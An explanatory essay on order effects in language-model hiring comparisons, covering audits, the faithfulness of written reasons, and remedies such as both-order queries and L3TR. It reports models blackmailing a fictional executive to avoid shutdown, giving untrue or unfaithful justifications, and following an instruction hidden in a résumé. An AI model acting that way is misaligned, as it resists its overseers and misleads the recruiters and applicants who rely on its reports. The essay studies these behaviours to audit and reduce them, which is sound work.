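Suppose a company needs a payroll manager. Anna has nine years of payroll experience and no professional certificate, while Mark has four years and a certificate. The model runs at temperature 0 and explains each choice.

| Listed first | Chosen | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna | Her nine years of payroll experience outweigh Mark's certificate. |
| Mark | Mark | His certificate shows current knowledge of payroll rules, which matters more than extra years in the job. |

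Both reasons are factually accurate, but each presents a different fact as more important. The résumés and the job description stayed the same, so only the change in order can explain why the winner changed. Neither reason mentions the order.

The merits that the models cite may still have affected the choice. In Yin and colleagues' example, the bonus for coming first changes the result only when two applicants are close. Anna's experience may bring her close enough for the bonus to matter, and without that experience she might lose in either position. In that case her experience is a cause of her win, but the written reason leaves out the bonus that decided it.

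This argument works only if the order caused the reversal, so an auditor first has to rule out chance and the effect of the labels.

### What the order audits recorded

No published hiring audit appears to record which merits a model cites when it compares the same two applicants in both orders. Yin and colleagues asked their models for a name and no explanation. The 22 models in Rozado's hiring audit wrote long answers, but Rozado extracted only the name of the chosen applicant.

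The remark in Rozado's newsletter that the models' answers lack principled reasoning is an impression, not based on a count of the reasons the models cited. The published article says more cautiously that the order effect suggests the models "are not reasoning from first principles" in this task.

Categorizing the answers from Rozado's audit would not fill the gap, because the test requires CVs that change places and his probably stayed in the same order. If so, a model that chose the first CV twice was choosing the same CV, and could truthfully have cited the same merits each time.

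*Small Changes, Big Impact* tested pairs of résumés in both orders, and its 18 models had to explain each choice in one version of the prompt. However, the paper averages the results over the two orders and analyses the verdicts, not the merits cited in the explanations. The résumés in each pair also differed in only one section, so the models had few differences to cite.

Castleman and colleagues read some of their models' justifications and found that the models sometimes acknowledged that two applicants were equally qualified, then chose one for an untrue reason, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. They do not report how often this happened or whether the applicants' order decided those cases. The models were allowed to abstain, so having to pick a winner cannot explain the false reasons.

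A model can mention order in its explanation when the candidates differ in no other way. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) adapts a 1946 experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people's impression of a person depends on which adjectives they hear first. The paper describes two job candidates with the same six adjectives, listing the favourable ones first for one candidate and last for the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to choose, explaining that the candidates differed only in the order of the list. The experiment varied the order of adjectives within each description, not the order of the candidates. Two real résumés always differ in other ways that a model can cite.

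### How an auditor could code the reasons

The missing test would use pairs like Anna and Mark, in which each applicant has a different strength. The auditor would show the model each pair in both orders, with the labels counterbalanced, and ask for a choice and a reason. Coders who did not know the order would record which merit the model gave as decisive, whether the résumés support it, and any mention of the order.

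If the models behaved like those in Rozado's hiring audit, at least 27% of pairs would change winners, so about 1,100 pairs would be enough to produce 300 reversals for the test to analyse.

A change in the cited merit would not mean much by itself, because any argument for Mark is likely to mention something that Mark has. The auditor should compare it with how much the reasons vary when the same applicant wins twice. The auditor could also ask the model, in a separate prompt with no applicants, whether experience or a certificate matters more for the job. If it answers "experience", its reason for choosing Mark contradicts that answer.

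Another check is to estimate, from the decisions alone, how much each factor influences the model's choices, as *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* does for freelancers' profiles. If certificates have little influence across hundreds of choices, a written reason that cites one as decisive is suspect.

The coders would also need a category for reasons that use the same qualification for an applicant in one answer and against her in another. A model could praise Anna's nine years of experience as depth when it picks her, and call them a sign of outdated habits when it rejects her. Counting how often the word "experience" appears would not reveal this change.

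### Supplying the missing qualification

Coding shows what a reason cites, but not whether the cited merit affected the choice. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this with quiz questions, where the "candidates" were possible answers with short profiles. Small open-weight models picked an answer, then named an answer they had ruled out and a fact missing from its profile. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again.

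Any added sentence might change a choice, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. Rastogi then tested both sentences on an option that the model had not mentioned.

In a run with three models and 387 test items, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected option more often than the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). This suggests that the stated reasons sometimes affected the choice. But the difference was not significant with three other models, or when the original three chose among six options instead of four.

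The strongest result, which did not concern the stated reason, was that an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named than to one it hadn't mentioned. The named option may already have been closer to winning. Rastogi could check this explanation in only one model and found no support for it, but had very little data.

In about 32% of the specific complaints, the model said that a profile lacked a fact it actually contained.

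An auditor could adapt this method to the payroll example by adding a certificate to Anna's résumé in the order where Mark won. If Mark still won, the missing certificate was not why Anna had lost. If Anna won, the certificate itself might have mattered, or any improvement might have been enough because the contest was so close. To distinguish between these explanations, the auditor would need to replace the certificate with another useful qualification that the reason had not mentioned. An irrelevant sentence would not work because it would not make Anna a stronger applicant.

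Rastogi's experience also shows why automated coding needs a manual check. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, an early rule for reading the models' choices returned the option the model had just rejected. With that error, the analysis would have found six significant results instead of four.

### Influences that models leave out

The closest evidence on what written reasons omit comes from studies of other influences on hiring decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its reasoning. One language model proposes possible factors, such as gender or fluency in Spanish, and edits each application to make the factor more or less prominent. The model being tested decides on both versions. When the decision changes, another model reads the responses and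 judges whether they cited the factor as a justification.

A factor counts as unmentioned if it has a statistically significant effect and the responses cite it in at most 30% of the changed cases. A response that dismisses the factor as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but one that only repeats it from the résumé does not.

In the hiring test, seven models decided whether to interview applicants, using 1,336 combinations of a résumé and a job description. All seven had at least one unmentioned factor. Most of these factors were gender or race, with effects of about 3 to 5 percentage points in favour of women and applicants with names associated with Black Americans. Speaking Spanish raised an applicant's chance of an interview with QwQ-32B by 4 percentage points, and counted as unmentioned only for that model because the other six cited it too often.

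An example from the loan test closely resembles the payroll example. Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of an application that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The written reason for rejecting one was the applicant's debt relative to income. The other had the same debt and income, but the model approved it on the grounds that good creditworthiness outweighed the debt. Neither response cited religion.

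Across 2,500 loan applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. That figure probably exaggerates how often the model left out a real influence on its decision. The published p-value implies that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Many of these changes were probably due to chance, and in those cases there was no effect of religion to report.

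The net difference of about 90 applications is a quarter of the changed cases, so even a model that cited religion every time it changed the decision could have stayed below the 30% threshold. Still, 12.4% is only about half of that quarter, which suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 often failed to cite religion when it changed the decision. An auditor who counted mentions of order would also need to allow for chance reversals.

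Models can also describe an irrelevant trait as a merit. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compares applicants who express different attitudes to AI. Most of the models preferred other applicants to those sceptical of AI, and often justified this by calling the preferred applicant more "efficient" or "strategic". These observations come from reading the answers, without counts. Because the applicants' attitudes were in the text, the reasons hint at their influence, but a recruiter could easily mistake "efficient" or "strategic" for an assessment of the applicant's work.

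Roy and colleagues found new faults in the justifications for all 93 decisions that changed to match an unauthorised request or an instruction hidden in a résumé. They found new faults in the justifications for 8 of the 2,098 decisions that did not change.

### Reasons written before the verdict

A language model produces text one token at a time and draws on what it has already written. A reason can therefore influence the verdict only if the model writes it first, although a reason written afterwards may still correctly describe what influenced the verdict.

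A reason written before the verdict may still not be faithful. The order of the applicants could affect which merits the model mentions, and those merits could then affect its verdict. The reason would then be part of how order influences the verdict, even though it never mentions order.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of a similar process for race and gender. The researchers had Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons before answering, decide whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job. They kept each résumé the same but changed the applicant's name to suggest a Black or white woman or man. They chose eight résumés on which the model's decision varied from run to run.

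To estimate how much each kind of sentence changed the chance of an interview, the researchers generated 500 chains of reasoning for each résumé and name, restarted the model once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. For example, describing the applicant's earlier job as more senior made the model more likely to reject the applicant, as did mentioning irrelevant strengths such as speaking both English and Spanish.

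They then compared the reasoning about the Black woman with the reasoning about the white man. Sentences that helped an applicant tended to appear more often for the Black woman, though the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision.

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On this view, the applicant's name slightly shifts many small steps in the model's reasoning, such as which part of the résumé it brings up next. The verdict then follows from the text the model has written, rather than the model picking a winner first and inventing an excuse afterward.

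The 77.5% figure is weaker evidence than the restarting experiment because it is based on correlations between sentences and decisions. A sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" predicts a rejection almost perfectly but has hardly any effect of its own. If the regression included sentences like that, it overstated the effect of the reasoning. The results also come from one small model, one job and résumés chosen because the decision was unstable.

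Macar and colleagues used a more direct test on multiple-choice questions. They gave a model a misleading hint, saved reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it, and pasted part of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual rather than a jump at one sentence.

The same test would work for order. An auditor could save the reasoning a model wrote with Anna listed first, remove any reference to her position, and paste it into a prompt that lists Mark first. If Anna won more often than she did without the pasted text, at least part of the order effect came through the reasoning. If the text made no difference, the order probably affected the verdict more directly.

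Some reasons that models write before a decision have almost no influence on it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues studied models that blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. The models sometimes wrote that their survival mattered more than ethics, but removing such statements from the reasoning barely changed the decision.

### Whether asking for a reason changes the verdict

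*Small Changes, Big Impact* compared prompts with and without a request for two or three sentences of explanation before the verdict. It found no sign that the request reduced the effect of irrelevant details. Such a reduction would be expected if writing a reason led a model to weigh the applicants more carefully.

In the direct comparisons, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest win rates grew slightly when models gave an explanation, from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points. The average distance from an even split between résumés with and without the added personal details grew from about 10 to 11 points. When models scored résumés separately, all the versions for a job should have tied for the top score, but the average group reached it for 30% of jobs without an explanation and 24% with one.

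The results suggest that asking for a short explanation did not reliably reduce bias. Bias fell in some models and rose in others, and none of the four tests for a consistent direction was significant. This is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that asking for explanations may amplify bias.

Averaging the two orders removes the order effect, so these figures do not show whether explanations changed it. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders, with and without an explanation, so anyone with their raw verdicts could check.

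*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures order effects with and without reasoning by comparing a model's judgements of the same pair of chatbot answers in both orders. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the average squared difference between the two judgements, even where it increased the average absolute difference. Squaring gives more weight to large differences, so reasoning seems to have made extreme reversals more common.

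Step-by-step reasoning usually reduced the order effect on Li and colleagues' exam questions, but when two applicants are similar, it may only produce a stronger argument for the one the model was already more likely to choose.

Many current models also reason at length before they write the answer the user sees. A short justification in that answer may come before the stated verdict but after the model has chosen an applicant in its reasoning. An auditor would need to see that reasoning to tell whether the justification came before the choice.

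### How people adjust the merits they cite

People also change their account of what a job requires to suit the applicant they favour. Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley showed this in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (2004), which reports six experiments on hiring and university admissions. In one experiment, men chose between a man and a woman for a job at a construction company. One applicant had more education and the other had more experience. The participants tended to favour the man, and they gave more weight to education when he had more of it. Both qualifications were respectable reasons to hire someone, so each choice could look unbiased.

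Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found a similar pattern in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). Their participants assessed a man or a woman for police chief, with either experience on the street or more formal education. Participants changed their view of what the job required so that whichever credentials the man had seemed more important. They did not see the men and women as having different strengths.

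In another experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen asked participants to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. This eliminated the discrimination, which is good evidence that the shifting criteria helped cause the biased decisions and were more than an excuse for them.

The payroll example has the same structure, with order in place of gender. Claude Sonnet 4's two accounts of the same debt are a real case of a model's weighting changing with an irrelevant detail, but one example does not show how common this is. The human experiments measured the shift in criteria systematically, but no hiring audit has yet done this for the order of applicants.

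People may shift the reasons they give because they want to appear fair, to themselves as well as to others, but a model could show the same shift because a persuasive explanation usually mentions the strengths of the person it recommends. Unlike a person, a model also keeps no memory of its first choice, so an auditor can collect its explanations for the same pair in both orders.

### What an unfaithful reason is good for

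One could defend written reasons by arguing that a recruiter needs a case for the applicant, not an account of how the model works. Anna does have nine years of experience, which is a good reason to interview her. Human managers are also expected to give relevant reasons for a decision, although they may not know everything that influenced them.

A model's written reason can be useful for some purposes even if it doesn't reflect how the model made its choice. If the reason cites specific facts, a recruiter can check them against the résumé and notice when the model has missed a requirement. The reason can also reveal a bad decision, such as when the model cites better formatting that does not exist.

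The defence is weaker when someone uses the reason to judge whether the choice was sound. A recruiter who approves any choice with a true and relevant reason would approve Anna in one order and Mark in the other, so the review would catch factual errors but miss the order effect.

A written reason can mislead the losing applicant about what would have changed the result, even when what it says about him is true. If the employer tells Mark that he lost because he had too little experience, he may spend years gaining more, although the same résumé would have won if it had been listed first.

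A recruiter who reads both reasons can see that Anna has more experience, that Mark has a certificate, and that the model does not consistently favor either qualification. The recruiter can then decide what the job needs. If the software asks only once, the recruiter sees a convincing reason to choose one applicant and cannot know that the model would have produced an equally convincing reason to choose the other.

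## Ways to reduce the order effect and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the applicants before each call to the model. This takes a line of code and no extra calls, but researchers disagree about how much it helps.

### The dispute over random order

Yin and colleagues object that shuffling "simply randomizes the option that benefits from the bias". An applicant still wins because of her place in the list. If a model always picks the first-listed applicant, as GPT-4o-mini did among the strongest résumés, shuffling makes the choice random, though it still looks like an assessment.

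Shuffling is still arguably fairer than using a fixed list, because it gives every applicant the same chance of the favoured position and breaks any link between position and group membership. A list sorted by surname puts the same people near the end at every employer that sorts that way. A fresh shuffle for each vacancy spreads that disadvantage among applicants. Shuffling also prevents anyone from gaining an advantage by applying early.

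The two claims are compatible because one is about the quality of the choice and the other is about which applicants the errors affect. If the stronger applicant wins 90% of the time when listed first and 70% when listed second, she wins 80% of the time on average when the order is shuffled, and more shuffling doesn't raise that figure. An employer needs another method to make better choices, but shuffling is still worthwhile without one.

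The software has to randomize the order separately for each comparison. If it shuffles the pool once and then compares everyone in that order, the applicant at the top of the shuffled list is listed first in all of her comparisons.

### Asking in both orders

The usual next step is to ask the model twice, reversing the order of the applicants the second time, and accept a winner only if it picks the same person both times. Whoever comes first should be labelled "Candidate A" each time, so that the reversal also cancels any preference for the letter.

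The rule removes every win that depends on the order alone. It does not remove preferences for names or writing styles, which remain when the order is reversed, or wins that come from luck.

It also raises the question of what to do with the disagreements. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses models to pick the best of several solutions to a problem, settles them at random. In a forced choice, this gives each applicant exactly the same chance as a single call in random order. Let X₁ be 1 if the stronger applicant wins in one order and 0 if she loses, and let X₂ be the same for the other order. Under the rule, her chance of winning is 1 if she wins both, 0 if she loses both and 1/2 if the answers differ, which is always

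(X₁ + X₂)/2.

A single call in random order picks one of the two answers with equal probability, so her chance is again (X₁ + X₂)/2. The second call therefore doesn't make the choice more accurate if a coin flip settles the disagreements. It does show which pairs the order decided, but that information is worth paying for only if the employer has a better way to settle them than a coin flip.

### Measured gains in essay scoring

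No hiring study appears to have measured how much the both-orders rule improves the choice of applicants. The closest measurement comes from a study of student essays, *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025), in which five models compared pairs of essays in both orders. A win counted as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5. If the two orders disagreed, or either produced a tie, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers then trained a small network to turn the comparisons into scores.

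The table shows the results for essays by people learning English. The last two columns give agreement with human scores, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Judgements that changed with the order | Agreement, one order | Agreement, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 51.4% | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 0.628 | 0.633 |
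| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 0.648 | 0.645 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 0.664 | 0.658 |

The correction helped the models with the largest order effects and slightly hurt the two with the smallest. On a second set of essays, by American school students, the changes were even smaller, ranging from a gain of 0.009 to a loss of 0.003.

This is probably partly because Shibata and Miyamura already drew their pairs in random order. Each essay's score rests on many comparisons, and the essay came first in some and second in others, so much of the order effect cancels out without any correction. Some of the gains may also come from the extra calls to the model, because asking in both orders doubles the number of calls and more comparisons improved the scores anyway.

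The study is therefore a poor guide to choosing between two finalists, because the order effect cannot cancel out in a single comparison.

### Averaging over longer lists

With more than two applicants, an employer can ask in several orders and average the results. Covering all of them quickly becomes impossible, since four applicants have 24 orders and ten have 3,628,800. Fortunately, it is enough for a preference for particular places to cancel if each applicant appears in each place equally often, which is the principle behind the "balanced permutation" in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026). Four orders will do for four applicants:

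| Call | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | Beth | Carl | Dev |
| 2 | Beth | Carl | Dev | Anna |
| 3 | Carl | Dev | Anna | Beth |
| 4 | Dev | Anna | Beth | Carl |

This arrangement is called a Latin square. Beth comes straight after Anna in three of the four calls, so if a strong neighbour makes an applicant look worse, Beth is repeatedly at a disadvantage. A better square uses the orders Anna–Beth–Dev–Carl, Beth–Carl–Anna–Dev, Carl–Dev–Beth–Anna and Dev–Anna–Carl–Beth. Each applicant still appears once in each place, and now also comes directly after every other applicant exactly once.

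Yin and colleagues also object to averaging, arguing that a strong order effect gives all the applicants equal scores. This is true when the auditor averages picks. If the first-listed applicant always wins, Anna and Mark get one win each. Averaging the model's probabilities can still show a difference between them. Suppose the model gives Anna a 95% chance of being picked when she is listed first and 15% when Mark is. Her average is 55%, a slight lead that is lost when only picks are counted. But these probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

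In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the order effect remains after averaging. They trained a decision model with 1.7 billion parameters, a type of model that reads a question and a set of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. They tested eight remedies on it, using tasks that involved answering exam questions, sorting customer requests and choosing the next step on a website. None of the tasks involved hiring.

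The last column of the table is the gap between the model's average accuracy and the share of questions it got right in every order tested.

| Remedy | Text processed, relative to no remedy | Average accuracy | Lost in the worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 67.9% | 10.4 points |
| Average over 2 random orders | 2× | 68.3% | 7.0 |
| Average over 4 | 4× | 68.5% | 5.0 |
| Average over 8 | 8× | 68.7% | 3.5 |
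| Shortlist, then average over rotations | 14–32× | 68.5% | 0 |
| Divide out the preference for each place | about 1× | 67.9% | 12.5 |
| Train on reshuffled options | 1× | 68.6% | 9.8 |
| Tree attention, added after training | 1× | 66.8% | 0 |
| Tree attention, used in training | 1× | 67.9% | 0 |

Each doubling of the calls removed about a third of the remaining loss. Averaging worked less well on longer lists. With eight random orders, the loss was 0.1 points for 4 options and 2.8 points for 60. Rotating the list, as in the first Latin square above, did slightly worse than random orders on questions with ten options, even though it used ten calls instead of eight. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because rotation barely changes which options are next to each other.

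### Ties, single scores and repeated sampling

Allowing ties requires no extra calls and stops order from deciding between applicants the model rates as equal. It leaves the order effect between unequal applicants, and the employer still has to break the ties.

Scoring each applicant in a separate prompt removes the order effect between applicants, but the scores often tie and are sensitive to a résumé's wording. A smaller order effect can remain within each prompt, because a model may lean towards the scores or criteria that come first in the scoring guide. This is unlikely to favour whoever applied first if every applicant is scored with the same guide.

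Applicants need to be scored in separate prompts to avoid the order effect. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) examines models that score several documents individually in one prompt. Five trained models ranked the documents about equally well, but when the order changed, the sets of documents that passed a cutoff overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84. An employer who scored twenty applicants in one prompt and interviewed everyone above 80 could therefore interview different people if the applicants were reordered. None of the prompt changes tested in the study solved the problem.

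Yin and colleagues recommend repeated sampling at a higher temperature, which can reveal a preference that the order hides but not whether that preference reflects merit. It is also by far the most expensive remedy. They sensibly suggest treating a strong order effect as a reason to send a pair for further evaluation or human review. Their suggestion that primacy may indicate two strong applicants and recency two weak ones is riskier, because newer models have shown recency where the older ones would have shown primacy.

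### The cost for 100 applicants

A pool of n applicants contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes n(n − 1) calls to the model. For 100 applicants, that is 9,900 calls, and each résumé appears in 198 of them.

The table converts calls into tokens using the average lengths in the recruitment data behind L3TR, which are 1,214 tokens for a résumé and 352 for a job description. The token counts leave out the instructions and the model's answers.

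| Procedure | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Score each applicant alone | 100 | 0.16 million |
| Score everyone, then compare five finalists in both orders | 120 | 0.21 million |
| Knockout tournament, both orders | 198 | 0.55 million |
| Merge sort, both orders | up to 1,146 | 3.2 million |
| Every pair once, in random order | 4,950 | 13.8 million |
| Every pair in both orders | 9,900 | 27.5 million |
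| Every pair, 800 samples | 3,960,000 | 11 billion |

The knockout is cheap but unforgiving. An applicant who would win 95% of her comparisons gets through seven rounds only 70% of the time.

Comparing only a sample of the pairs is a compromise. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), which ranks research papers, reports a high-quality ranking from fewer than 2% of all pairs. That percentage would be too low for a small pool, because 2% of the pairs among 100 applicants is 99 comparisons, or about two per applicant.

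*SABER-Math* (2026) ranks 150 mathematical texts with a Swiss tournament, in which each round matches items with similar records. The tournament used 1,500 comparisons instead of the 11,175 needed to cover every pair, and only 700 pairs ended up in a different order from the full ranking. Each text was compared 20 times. At that rate, 100 applicants would need 1,000 comparisons, or 2,000 calls if each pair is compared in both orders. The drawback is that a Swiss tournament matches close competitors, and order tends to matter most in those pairs.

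Scoring every applicant and then comparing the finalists takes little more computation than scoring alone. It resembles the shortlisting method that Liu and colleagues tested, which eliminated the order effect without lowering average accuracy. Its weakness is that a good applicant who scores too low in the first stage never reaches the comparison.

### Correcting the verdicts afterwards

If a language model always favoured the applicant shown first by the same amount, an employer could measure that amount once and subtract it. Statisticians have long made this correction in comparisons between people or products. *DIAL* (2026) applies it to language models by including display order as a variable in the statistical model of who wins.

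The size of the order effect has to be measured separately for each language model. Zhang and colleagues estimated it for three models that compared summaries of news articles. Their estimates imply that, given two equally good summaries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would choose the second about 1.2 times as often as the first, GPT-4o-mini about 3 times as often, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 110 times as often.

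A single correction per model may still be too crude. In the test by Liu and colleagues, dividing out the model's average preference for each position increased the loss in the worst order from 10.4 points to 12.5. They conclude that the order effect mostly varied from question to question, so there was little general preference to remove. The same problem could arise with résumés. If the direction of the effect depends on quality, as Yin and colleagues found, a correction fitted to strong résumés would worsen the effect among weak ones.

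### Training a model to ignore order

Developers can also reduce the order effect during training. Some reward a model for giving the same verdict in both orders, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* reports that penalising a model when a document's score changed with the order made its decisions more stable without making its rankings worse. Liu and colleagues found that simply showing a model the same examples in new orders did little to reduce the effect.

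*Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, by Silin Du and Hongyan Liu of Tsinghua University, presents L3TR, the most thorough attempt to reduce the order effect in recruitment. Their main dataset came from a human resources company and contained 29,057 résumés, 1,198 job postings and 30,810 recruiter-approved matches. Each test gave the model one matching résumé and 14 chosen at random, labelled A to O.

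Du and Liu measured the effect of position by moving the matching résumé through all 15 positions and shuffling the labels, so that no letter was tied to one position. They measured the effect of the label by giving the matching résumé a capital letter and the other 14 the lower-case letters a to n, always in the same sequence. This let them change the matching résumé's label without changing any others. If the labels had been A to O, changing the top résumé's label from A to C would have meant relabelling the résumé that was already C.

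The tests showed that ordinary training on lists had taught the model a spurious link between a résumé's letter and its position in the list. The model did best when the matching résumé was labeled A and listed first, labeled D and listed fourth, or labeled G and listed seventh.

L3TR changes the training in three ways:

- Most of the tokens in a résumé can draw only on that résumé. The first ten can draw on the whole prompt, so the model compares applicants through these short summaries.
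- The model numbers the words of every résumé as if it came directly after the job posting, so the last résumé is no further from the posting than the first.
- The labels in each training example are a random draw from a larger set, which keeps the model from associating a letter with a place.

Du and Liu measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the matching résumé comes top, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. With shuffled labels, the gap between the best and worst places fell from 0.2081 under ordinary training to 0.0140 with L3TR. Accuracy rose as well:

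| Method | Matching résumé ranked first |
|---|---|
| Small model without training | 7.9% |
| GLM-4, a large commercial model | 68.2% |
| Small model, ordinary training on lists | 70.5% |
| L3TR | 79.5% |
| L3TR with two further corrections | 81.0% |

The three changes depend on one another. Without the restriction on what text the model can use when processing each résumé, it ranked the right résumé first 52.5% of the time, far worse than with ordinary training.

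Another correction divides each applicant's probability by the model's average probability for that label and position, estimated from 100 examples. It raised the ordinarily trained model from 70.5% to 77.6%. The same kind of correction failed for Liu and colleagues, perhaps because their model had no general preference as strong.

The other correction sorts the résumés by their similarity to the job posting before the model sees them, so that likely matches come first. This improves accuracy by using the model's preference for earlier résumés, not by reducing it. An applicant whose résumé uses unusual vocabulary would be placed later in the list, and the model would then be less likely to favor her because of that position.

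The results are encouraging, but 14 random résumés are much easier to reject than 14 serious applicants. A stable average across places doesn't prove that the same applicant wins in every order. The recruiters' approvals served as the correct answers, so a model could learn their biases. Du and Liu leave fairness to future work. An employer can apply L3TR only to a model whose internal workings it can change.

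Tree attention did best in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. The model processes each option with access to the question but not to the other options, and gives every option the same starting position. It therefore processes each option the same way in any order and compares them only at the end. Tree attention was as accurate as ordinary training and almost as fast. With this method too, an employer who uses a commercial chatbot would have to wait for the developer to offer it.

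### When the two orders disagree

Most employers can change only what they ask the model and how often. If they ask in both orders and the winner changes, they should treat the applicants as tied rather than keep the first answer. The best response to a tie is to interview both applicants where possible. If there is room for only one, the employer can apply a rule set in advance, ask a person to decide, or draw lots.

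A declared rule might prefer the applicant with more experience in the most important skill. It costs little, anyone can check whether the employer followed it, and it keeps the criteria from shifting to suit a favoured applicant, as they did in Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments. But a rule can favour a group, as "earliest application wins" may, and it disadvantages the same people every time. If the criterion matters, it arguably should have been in the job description that the model read.

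A human reviewer can apply judgement that the model lacks to pairs whose winner changes when the résumés are swapped. The workload depends on the hiring stage. If 27% of pairs change winners, as Rozado's audit suggests for close matches, comparing every pair would leave about three to review among five finalists and more than 1,300 among 100 similar applicants. The reviewer may also defer to the model. Roy and colleagues cite a résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which a model's biased recommendations altered reviewers' decisions. Withholding the model's choices until the reviewer has decided would avoid this. The reviewer should also see the two résumés in random order, since people have order effects too.

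A lottery gives both applicants an equal chance without any claim that one is better. However, a disagreement between the two orders can hide a real preference, and choosing at random discards that information. Applicants may also resent losing a job to chance, although with a single call in one order they could lose it because of their place in the list without anyone knowing.

Whichever method the employer chooses, settling disputed pairs one at a time can produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, leaving no overall winner. It is safer to count each disputed pair as half a win for each applicant, add up the wins across the shortlist, and use the tie-break only if two applicants tie for first place.
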